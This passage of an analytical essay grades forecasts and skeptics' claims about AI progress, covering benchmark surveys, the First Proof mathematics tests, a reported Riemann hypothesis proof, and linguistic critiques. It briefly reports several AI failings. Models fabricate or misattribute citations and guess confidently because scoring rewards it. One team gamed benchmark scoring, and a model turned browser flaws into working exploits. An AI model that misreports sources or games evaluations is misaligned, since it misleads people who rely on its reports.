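| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

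The accurate forecast of a twentyfold rise on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had already pushed the score to 24% by the time many people answered. The OSWorld forecast is slightly less accurate than it first appeared, because Epoch AI later raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. With that revision, the median forecast was too low by more than ten points on two benchmarks, too high by seven points on one, and almost exactly right on two.

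Epoch AI read the forecasters' explanations for their Cybench predictions and found two likely mistakes. Some forecasters argued that the tasks were hard instead of extending the trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. A similar misjudgment may have affected forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings. The median forecast gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. Many respondents had doubted that models could give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

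The respondents were worse at predicting AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected about half the revenue that the three companies reached and three times the actual level of public concern. Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, since the true total at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Even from that figure, the threefold growth that the bolder respondents expected would have given only $19.2 billion.

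The half of respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as well as those who expected a longer wait. One reason is that people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, and Eli Lifland, whose median at one point was around 2031. Erdil's timeline is longer largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards AGI. A test of benchmark forecasts can't settle that disagreement, however many questions it includes.

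### Whether forecasters have learned

One-year forecasts seem to have improved, but the earlier and later forecasts came from different people answering different questions. The Hypermind forecasters missed the 2022 MATH score by almost 38 percentage points, while the largest benchmark miss in AI Digest's 2025 survey was 20. AI Digest recruited its respondents through social media and its own newsletter, and 73% said they had some professional or academic experience with AI. They already expected rapid progress and took the survey in a year of rapid progress, so their accuracy isn't evidence that anyone learned from an earlier mistake.

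Hypermind's forecasters tried again in 2022, and their median forecast for the next year's MMLU score was 72.5%. Steinhardt said publicly that this was too low, because combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%. The result again fell far outside their predicted range. Steinhardt had thought the first MATH forecasts too bold, but he learned and went on to make well-judged forecasts of his own.

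In 2026 even people who follow AI closely have had trouble choosing milestones hard enough to last a year. One of the easier predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* was that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, the kind of problem every model had failed in 2025. In July, several systems got perfect scores. A harder prediction, that a model would write ten hours of excellent text adventure from a one-paragraph prompt, was still clearly unmet when the author checked.

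*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, concludes that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to check anyone's calibration. It adds that systems often reach nearly the highest possible score on a leading benchmark within two years of its release. Forecasters therefore get only one or two rounds of practice on a benchmark before it stops being useful.

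### Three tests of research mathematics

Mathematics changed more in 2026 than any of these forecasters had expected, and people took public positions at each stage. The skeptics were right at first. In October 2025, Weil had made the same mistaken claim as Bubeck about ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) called it an embarrassing blunder, and Marcus described those who had taken the claim on trust as "people believing what they want to believe."

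On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians began a more careful test called First Proof. They published ten lemmas (minor theorems used to prove larger ones) from their own unreleased work and kept the proofs encrypted for a week so that anyone with an AI system could try to find them. The launch paper, *First Proof* (2026), warned that ten questions were too few for a benchmark.

On 14 February, the day the proofs came out, Howlett (2026) wrote in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians". The organizers had tried the best public models and got only two correct proofs, one of them nearly identical to a proof that already existed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that six of his company's ten attempts were probably right, but mathematicians had already noticed possible holes in at least one.

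Experts needed more than a day to check the proofs. By 16 March, OpenAI appeared to have five right and Google DeepMind six, though experts disagreed about one of DeepMind's. Howlett (2026) reported in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the two companies together had at least partly solved as many as eight of the ten problems. Pachocki's forecast was only slightly too optimistic.

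The mathematician Daniel Litt, who had no part in First Proof, said in February that he had expected "maybe two to three" correct solutions from public models. In March he said that the performance was "higher than I expected". His forecast for public models was very good, since the organizers had got two correct solutions and outsiders who linked several models together added one more. He was presumably surprised by the companies' unreleased systems, which no outsider could have tried beforehand. OpenAI's had also received some "expert feedback" from mathematicians, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of public models.

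In the second round, the organizers ran everything themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes four systems built on public models, which had 24 hours and no human help. About 30 specialists then graded the anonymous answers as they would journal submissions. At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, and one proof used a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

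The best system, a program called ProofCouncil that consults several companies' models, solved six or seven of the ten problems. Scientific American titled its article *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, and Husain (2026) had a harsher title, *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*. But no humans took the test. Each problem's authors had solved it at their own pace, and nobody measured how many of the other nine they could have solved in a day. The organizers had also picked problems that several strong models failed to solve in 30 minutes, so the score is lower than it would be on a random sample of lemmas.

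The referees' specific complaints were more useful than the headlines. The systems explained routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hard ones, sometimes by citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Several answers to one problem copied an earlier paper's terminology, and even its labels, without citing it. These are the best kind of claim about present failures, because the organizers published the answers and anyone can check the complaints against them.

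The top score rose in the third round, on 14 October. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, had solved seven, and that at least one system had solved each problem. Two other systems scored four and three, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The one that scored three had declined to answer five problems, which was sensible because wrong answers could now lose points. A system built on a model that anyone can download solved none. Citations had improved but were still adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

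ProofCouncil and OpenAI's entry each solved two more problems than in June. Each round had only ten problems, so luck alone could explain the difference. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also warns against pooling the rounds, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. Other evidence from that autumn shows the direction of change much more clearly.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company says it fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete computer-checked proofs accompanied 42%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and his co-authors consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

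OpenAI had set its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are roughly 9% of what it tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) found a similar rate with an early version of GPT-6 Astra, which settled five of 68 Erdős conjectures over repeated attempts. On 56 of the others, it made 172 complete attempts without solving any. In the same month, a critic could truthfully say that the best model failed on more than nine in ten famous problems, and an insider could truthfully say that it was solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Either statement would mislead a listener who heard it alone.

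### The Riemann hypothesis

One of the October papers took a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function, a formula that controls how prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis is that all the function's "nontrivial" zeros, the hard-to-locate inputs where it equals zero, have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had known only that the real part lies between 0 and 1, excluding a thin sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

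On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced the full proof that he and Claude had found. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, and written versions run to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean communities certified it the next day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists what they checked:

- The formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.
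- The code compiles.
- It proves that statement and not some other one.
- It doesn't exploit a bug in Lean's core.

Hardly anyone had expected it. The central estimate on Metaculus was still in the 2040s in July, and was 2035 a few days before the announcement. In October Terence Tao had suggested 2050, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). Mowshowitz cautions that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected it somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026.

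Forecasters whose median was 2035 may still have thought a proof in 2026 was possible. If the chance of a proof is the same every year and the cumulative chance reaches one half after nine years, the chance is about 7% in any one year and 0.8% in any 40 days. Claude did worse than this in an answer posted by the forecaster Peter Wildeford and reproduced by Mowshowitz. It gave a proof within a 40-day window a 0.05% chance and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

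Alpöge, who had been working with an unreleased model, was better informed. His own timeline ends on 16 November with the proof of a more general version, so for four days he knew the answer to a question that, according to the public forecast, would not be settled for another nine years. This advantage gave Anthropic's staff good reason to be confident about the Riemann hypothesis that week, but no comparable reason to be confident about when AI will do most jobs.

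Some earlier statements are harder to grade. Before the proof, Claude had raised the share of zeros known to have a real part of 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* quoted an expert who saw "no pathway" from the approaches behind that result to the hypothesis. The expert may have been right about those approaches and didn't say that AI was nowhere near a proof, though a reader who drew that conclusion was wrong.

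Marcus's record is similar. Häggström recounts that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. A model had a central part in a proof 26 months later, which shows that the ambition was much less fanciful than Marcus made it sound. The proof doesn't refute a forecast of his, because he gave no date or probability. He has since acknowledged progress, calling an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026). He now claims that current AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis without a mathematician as good as Alpöge. A lab could refute this by having a model prove it alone.

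A few people look prescient after the episode, but they deserve less credit than they seem to. The night before the announcement, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years off, and he answered that nobody should be sure about that any more. He was right, but he told the story only after the proof was out. A reader then commented on Aaronson's blog that he had confidently predicted it and had bet a penny on it. Readers who had made confident predictions that failed had no reason to comment that day.

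Within about a week, the estimated chance on real-money markets that someone will settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. That problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Mowshowitz thinks that 5% was too low and that the jump was an overreaction. Marcus's bet with Brundage has the same deadline, the end of 2027.

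## What linguists and cognitive scientists said models could not do, tested

Entrants in forecasting contests mostly predict scores and dates, while linguists and cognitive scientists usually claim that models lack some ability or that no model of a certain kind could ever have it. Five of their best-known claims concern meaning, common sense, grammar, combining familiar parts, and whether a machine could learn human-like intelligence from data.

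### Performance and competence

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A tired person who garbles a sentence still knows English, and a tourist who recites one perfect sentence of Finnish doesn't know Finnish. Testers can misjudge an AI model's competence in both directions, because the model may fail when the test is bad or pass when it has memorised the answers.

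*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) gives an example of a doubtful failure. Some critics asked models to pretend that "glart" meant both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing, and then to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, weren't sure of the answer themselves, because the question doesn't establish who pleases whom. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics wanted and pointed out the same gap. Futrell and Mahowald admit that they picked an unusually odd question. They also note that a model may judge sentences by a different process from the one it uses to write them, so a wrong verdict is weak evidence that it lacks grammar.

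Doubtful successes are just as common. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of everyday argument. Two researchers then added a copy of each question with one part negated, and BERT's score fell to the level of random guessing. The model had been relying on words that happened to appear more often with the right answers.

For safety work, the two mistakes have different consequences. If a model fails to give dangerous help only because of how the testers phrased the request, someone else may find a phrasing that works. If it passes a safety test because it saw the test in training, nobody has learned how it will behave in a new situation.

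### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language, its observable part, such as marks on a page or sounds, has "no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intents people use them to convey, and understanding as working out the intent from the expression. They use "language model" for any system that learns only by predicting strings of text. Its training data never includes intents, so by these definitions it has nothing to learn meaning from.

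Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus who knows no English taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts the cable and poses as one of the islanders. He manages the small talk, but when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, he can only reply with vague praise. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, he can't help. Searle's Chinese room passes every test of behaviour, but Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail a sensitive enough one, so part of their argument can be tested.

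Bender and Koller tried two prompts on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. In one, a man with a few sticks asks a survival expert how to deal with a bear. The model's suggestions included punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. The other was "Three plus five equals". Over five attempts, the model answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number at all. Bender and Koller wrote that the arithmetic problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

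That prediction had failed before Bender and Koller presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had published results for GPT-3, which also learned purely by predicting text. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved all the two-digit additions in OpenAI's test and about 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so memorised answers explain very little of the three-digit score. Bender and Koller might object that worked examples supply more than form, but GPT-3 got about three-quarters of the two-digit additions right without any examples.

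The bear example is harder to grade because today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but their developers have also trained them on images, human ratings and the results of running code. Bender and Koller said their argument doesn't cover systems with such extra information. They also conceded that a model might learn what Java programs do from public code, because some of that code includes tests listing inputs and expected outputs. So the success of modern chatbots doesn't refute their thesis, but we also can't infer much from it about the products people now use.

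The prediction about answers probably failed because the story makes the octopus's evidence look limited. He overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model reads a large share of what people have written about bears, rope and sticks. That text contains enough about weight and strength for a system to give useful advice even if it couldn't recognise a bear.

*To Dissect an Octopus* calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". On that reading, a model that passed them would still not have meaning. Bender and Koller treat translation the same way. They write that if a model trained on unpaired texts in two languages ever translated as well as one trained on matched pairs, that might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Their thesis about meaning therefore predicts no test results, so no test result can refute it.

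### Marcus's lists

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and took the failures as a sign that it was time to invest in different approaches. In August he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis did the same for GPT-3. In one of their stories, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus and Davis concluded that more data gives a more fluent approximation to language but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence".

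By 2022 GPT-3 could solve most of the GPT-2 problems, and in 2023 GPT-4 could solve most of the GPT-3 ones. These successes are weaker evidence than they look, because both lists were public and the later models may have been trained on them and on discussions of the right answers. A fairer test would change the drinks and the symptoms. The lists also can't show how often GPT-3 failed. Marcus and Davis warned researchers not to treat their prompts as a benchmark, since the collection was unsystematic and repetitive and contained errors. OpenAI hadn't given them access to the model, so another researcher ran the prompts for them.

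In early 2025 Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of American states with their populations, areas and incomes, and it left some states out. After several more mistakes, he called the belief in imminent AGI an example of "the madness of crowds". Benjamin Todd noticed that Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from the previous May. Todd put the questions to o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers and that cost $20 a month. It listed all 50 states and correctly added a column for population density. Marcus had also asked ChatGPT to count the vowels in each Canadian province's name. Todd asked o1 to do this for the states instead, and it counted them correctly.

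Todd's check was quick, and he thought the tables probably still contained some errors. He also agreed with Marcus that AI agents did not yet work well. But he had shown that the best available models made none of the mistakes Marcus reported. Marcus's observation was true of the product most people used, and anyone deciding whether to trust free ChatGPT with a table should have taken it into account, but it was poor evidence about AGI.

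Most of Marcus's examples were accurate when he published them and out of date within about three years. His inference that AI needed a different approach held up less well, because larger models of the same basic kind fixed most of the failures. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from scale alone, since o1 also relied on a lot of extra training in reasoning. His complaint about trustworthiness has lasted much longer than any of his examples.

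### Impossible languages

In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language breaks rules that all human languages are supposed to obey. For example, it might negate a sentence by inserting a word after the third word. Chomsky holds that people are born with a universal grammar that rules such languages out. He argues that if models learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones, we can learn nothing about human language from models.

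The claim is unusually easy to test, since it implies that a model will learn both kinds of language equally fast. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, took a collection of English text and altered every sentence by a fixed recipe to make a series of artificial languages:

- In the shuffled languages, the words are out of order. The order may be random, may depend only on the length of the sentence, or may change only within small groups of neighbouring words.
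- In the reversed languages, all or part of each sentence runs backwards.
- In the "hop" languages, the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural comes four words or word fragments after the verb.

They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each language, five times with different random starting points, and tested them on new sentences. They measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal; lower is better. The surprisal of each word or fragment is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20.

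English was the easiest language for the models to learn, and random shuffles were the hardest. The languages with small local shuffles were close to English, and the reversed and hop languages were closer still. In a finer test, models gave the verb marker a higher probability when it came directly after the verb than when they had to count four places, though they did learn to count. When Kallini and colleagues swapped internal signals between models' runs on singular and plural sentences, all three hop models, including the one with normal marking, turned out to track the subject in much the same way. So impossible languages were harder for GPT-2 to learn, which contradicts Chomsky's "equal facility", but the difference was small for the languages that linguists find most interesting.

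Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objected that the hop experiment made the wrong comparison. Human languages often link distant words, but they do it by grammatical units such as "his very messy bookshelf", never by counting words. A fair comparison would put the marker after the verb's object in one language and four words after the verb in the other. The experiment compared a marker four words after the verb with one right next to it, so GPT-2's difficulty may have come only from the distance.

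Bowers and Mitchell (2025) object more broadly, in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, that any learner would struggle with the hardest languages in the experiment, which were random or used a different random order for each sentence length. They stress that models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who helped run the original study, answer that every impossible version was harder. Both descriptions fit the results, but the two sides disagree about whether a small gap supports Chomsky or refutes him.

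Tests on more languages gave conflicting answers. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on the same sentences in 12 languages, plus impossible versions of each language (shuffled or reversed). Every real language except Italian was easier for the model than all its own impossible versions throughout training, and the Italian exception was not statistically significant. The pattern was less clear across languages. For instance, mildly shuffled English was easier than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic.

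Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of alterations. One only swapped the first and third words or word fragments of a sentence, which leaves little extra to learn, and the real language was harder than this version in seven of the nine cases. But the real language was also harder than its full reversal in seven of nine, whereas Yang and colleagues found the reversal harder. Ziv and colleagues had split words up differently and used other training settings, and they admit that these choices could have changed the results. They add, reasonably, that a measure of what humans can learn should not depend on such details.

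All these experiments used GPT-2, which was tiny and old by 2025. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with up to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The table shows how much higher the perplexity was on each altered language than on ordinary English.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
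|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |
| Fixed order for each sentence length | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Even-numbered words first, then odd | 30% | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 2% | 1% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that scale lets models master impossible languages as long as the meaning is recoverable, which moves the evidence back towards Chomsky. The result is suggestive, but the larger models had already learned English before they saw the altered text. The experiment therefore measured how well they adapted to distorted English, not how well they could learn an impossible language from scratch. Size also explains less than the outer columns suggest. Within the Qwen family, the gap for fixed shuffles stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only in the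 14-billion model. Much of the drop from GPT-2 may come from the newer models' training rather than their size.

By late 2026 many of the researchers involved had stopped treating the question as a pass-or-fail test. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose training models on pairs of languages, finding out which features make one harder to learn, and redesigning the models until their difficulties match people's. The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. *Language Re-generation* (2026) points out that the boundary between possible and impossible languages is still not fully defined, and that one much-cited study tested a single person. Futrell and Mahowald cite another study in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one.

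Taken literally, Chomsky's claim that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages with "equal facility" is wrong for small models and closer to right for larger ones. He was also using the claim to argue about people. A related argument holds that children hear too little language to learn certain rules of grammar without innate help. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that models trained on only 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first few years, beat chance on every main category of such rules. Beating chance is far from mastery, but it means the text contains some of the evidence needed to learn these rules.

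If Chomsky's claim is right, models are more flexible learners than people, which gives alignment researchers no reason to expect them to be weak.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and that nothing in a neural network guarantees this ability, called systematicity. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this argument in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). In their test, SCAN, a network must translate simple commands into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. A person who learns a new verb, "dax", knows at once what "dax twice" means.

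When Lake and Baroni tested their networks on a random sample of held-back commands, the networks got nearly all of them right. Then they taught the networks "jump" only on its own, while showing "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. On commands that combined "jump" with other words, the best score was about 1%. On commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training, it was about 20%. The random test alone would have suggested that the networks had learned the rules.

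This was a sound present-failure claim about small networks trained only on SCAN. Many readers took it as support for the older view that neural networks can't be systematic, and Lake and Baroni later did more than anyone to refute that reading. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, they trained a standard network on many small artificial languages, changing the meanings of the words each time so that it had to infer each language from a few examples. People scored about 80% on a similar puzzle, and the network did about as well and made similar mistakes. It also solved the "jump" problem almost perfectly, but it still failed completely on sequences longer than those in its training.

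Google researchers had already handled long sequences in another way. In 2022 they gave a version of GPT-3 just 14 worked examples that broke each command into smaller commands and solved those in order. The model then got at least 99% on every form of SCAN, including the long sequences. With a more ordinary prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, the same model scored 16%. Anyone who had tried only the ordinary prompt would have reported a basic limitation. However, some of the improvement came from people deciding how to break up the problem, and the model may have seen SCAN in training, since the test had been online for four years.

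Nobody can properly repeat Lake and Baroni's test on a frontier model, because the companies don't publish their training data. Lake and Baroni could be sure that "jump twice" was new to their model because they had written all of its training data themselves. Controlled experiments on small models show that whether a model learns a grammatical rule or a shortcut depends on the details of training. Futrell and Mahowald describe networks that learned to turn statements into questions by using a shortcut based on word order. Later networks learned the proper grammatical rule from the same sentences because they were trained on a different task.

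For frontier models, the evidence is less direct but strong. In First Proof, several systems proved lemmas from mathematicians' unreleased work, which they could hardly have done without combining known steps in new ways. The same is true of writing most long computer programs. The critique seems to survive only as a claim about reliability. Researchers still find models that solve the familiar form of a problem but fail when someone changes a detail that shouldn't matter, so success on one version doesn't guarantee success on another.

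### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), the cognitive scientists and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most ambitious impossibility claim of recent years. They write that they "formally prove" that creating human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the time and resources required grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount would be enough. They conclude that any AI system built in the near future is, in their words, at best a decoy.

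Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the theorem and explains why he thinks it doesn't show this. The theorem imagines an engineer who can draw as many examples as needed of situations and of how people behave in them. The engineer has to find a program of limited length that satisfies:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

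Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B_s is the set of acceptable behaviours in that situation, and B is the set of all behaviours. The fraction is the chance that a random guess succeeds. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as the problem size n grows. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are acceptable, the program only has to succeed slightly more than 1% of the time. A proof that no efficient method can do even that well would be remarkable.

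The argument works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some efficient method can always find such a program.
2. Take a problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. It supplies pairs of inputs and answers, with a promise that either a short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin.
3. Give the pairs to the method. If it finds a program that beats chance, the first case holds, and if it doesn't, the second does.
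4. The method has now solved an intractable problem efficiently, so it cannot exist.

Guerzhoy finds the mistake in the third step. The method was supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the pairs in the known problem can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method that works on human behaviour might fail on those pairs, so the proof's conclusion does not follow. The proof does show that no efficient method can learn every such pattern, but computer scientists have known something like that since the 1980s.

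He supports this by arguing that the proof leads to absurd conclusions. The mathematics doesn't depend on the examples being about people. If they were photographs and labels from ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, the same proof would show that learning to label the photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done that successfully since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

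Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that learning methods can use. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people writing in English seldom produce random strings of letters. Van Rooij and colleagues limit the patterns to those a computer can generate efficiently, but Guerzhoy points out that this still includes scrambled codes designed to be unlearnable.

One possible repair is to argue that human behaviour includes some unlearnable patterns, because people can carry out any procedure, including encrypting messages. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper, the data could include the intermediate steps, which may make the pattern much easier to learn. Hiding the steps and the secret key would make prediction impossible, but for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

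Language models also give some reason to doubt the theorem's conclusion. They predict what people will write next far better than chance, which looks like a version of the task that is intractable according to the theorem. Success at one problem size doesn't refute the theorem, because it is about how difficulty grows as problems get larger. But for the same reason, the theorem sets no limit on any particular system, such as next year's model.

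Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-like intelligence is tractable, and nobody else has shown it either. A better proof of intractability might still turn up, though he thinks it would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the structure that real learning methods can exploit. Some psychologists have continued to cite the theorem as settled.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. It maintains that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems we would need to model to produce it. It objects to treating rising benchmark scores as evidence against this claim. To be useful to forecasters, the paper then needs to name some other result that would count, such as a machine succeeding at a task it predicts none will manage.

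### Criticisms that led to better tests

Critics have been more successful when they attacked the evidence for a capability than when they denied the capability itself. Their warnings about contamination (test questions or answers getting into a model's training data) are now routine. First Proof's organisers encrypted their proofs to prevent this, and developers now check their own results for it.

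In a 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos, Anthropic recalculated several scores using only the fifth of the questions that the model was least likely to have memorised. The scores fell considerably, even on a programming test designed to resist contamination, so the headline scores alone are an incomplete measure of what the model can do. Anthropic argued that memorisation couldn't explain most of the model's improvement. The drop may also overstate the effect of memorisation, since the questions a model hasn't memorised may be rarer and harder.

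The same report showed how much a success rate can depend on a few cases. In a simplified copy of the Firefox browser, Mythos turned security flaws into a working attack 72% of the time, while an earlier Anthropic model had managed about 1%. Nearly all of Mythos's successes used the same two flaws, and when Anthropic removed them, its rate fell to 4.4%. Someone defending a browser with those flaws should worry about the 72%, but an estimate of the model's general skill should start from the 4.4%.

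Other researchers have shown that some benchmarks measure the wrong thing. One team found that models could beat people at answering questions about X-rays even when the models weren't shown the X-rays. Another team got full marks on several major benchmarks by exploiting flaws in the scoring, without solving any of the tasks. Bender and Koller cited similar work on BERT's shortcuts in 2020, and that part of their paper has held up very well.

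The complaint that models state falsehoods confidently has also held up, and insiders now accept much of the critics' diagnosis. In September 2025 OpenAI researchers argued that most tests encourage models to guess, because they score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know". On one test of factual questions, the company's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. A newer model declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26%. The newer model gave slightly fewer correct answers, so a ranking by accuracy alone would have put o4-mini first despite its higher error rate.

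First Proof's later penalty for wrong answers serves the same purpose. The problem persists, but in harder material, as the poor citations in First Proof's third round show. It can take a specialist to notice that a cited paper doesn't contain the theorem it is cited for, whereas in 2020 anyone could see that a sip of grape juice isn't fatal.

### Which claims failed and which survived

The clearest failures were claims that models could not do a specific task. The claim about "three plus five" failed fastest, and the general version of the systematicity claim failed once researchers tried a different kind of training. Impossibility claims that named no task have not failed, but they have not given anyone a way to predict what a model will do.

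When critics said a model failed at something, they were usually right about the system they tested. Most of these claims were out of date within one to five years, and some already were when published, because a better model was on sale. A careful demonstration of failure is therefore good evidence about one model in one setting, but poor evidence about its successor.

Testing did not weaken the claims about understanding, because Bender and Koller's definition of meaning doesn't depend on what a model can do. Chomsky's claim held up better when tested on larger models than on small ones, although it was more about people than about machines.

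The critics' claims that held up best and did the most good were about how to test models. They said that a model might have seen the answers, might be using a shortcut, or might make errors that the score doesn't reflect. These claims don't require a theory of what neural networks can never do, and each can be checked again on every new model.

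## What practitioners said models would do, tested

Insiders have been setting dates for AI since Simon and Minsky, and the deadlines for several of their best-known recent forecasts, about radiologists, driverless cars and programming, have now passed. A missed forecast can be late or wrong, but it makes sense to call it late only if the event has since happened. Otherwise, a forecaster could call any failure late forever. The Brier score doesn't distinguish between the two, but an alignment team that believed a late forecast merely had its safeguards ready early, while one that believed a wrong forecast may have spent years on a problem that never arose.

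### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks then at Google, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten. The longer deadline passed in autumn 2026.

Hinton's advice was wrong. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training positions in radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than when he gave it. His forecast about AI's ability is harder to judge. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to sort mammograms and mark suspicious areas found 29% more breast cancers than radiologists using the usual procedure, and did 44% less reading. So AI can already do part of the job very well, though radiologists remained in charge in that trial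 and it covered only one kind of scan. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

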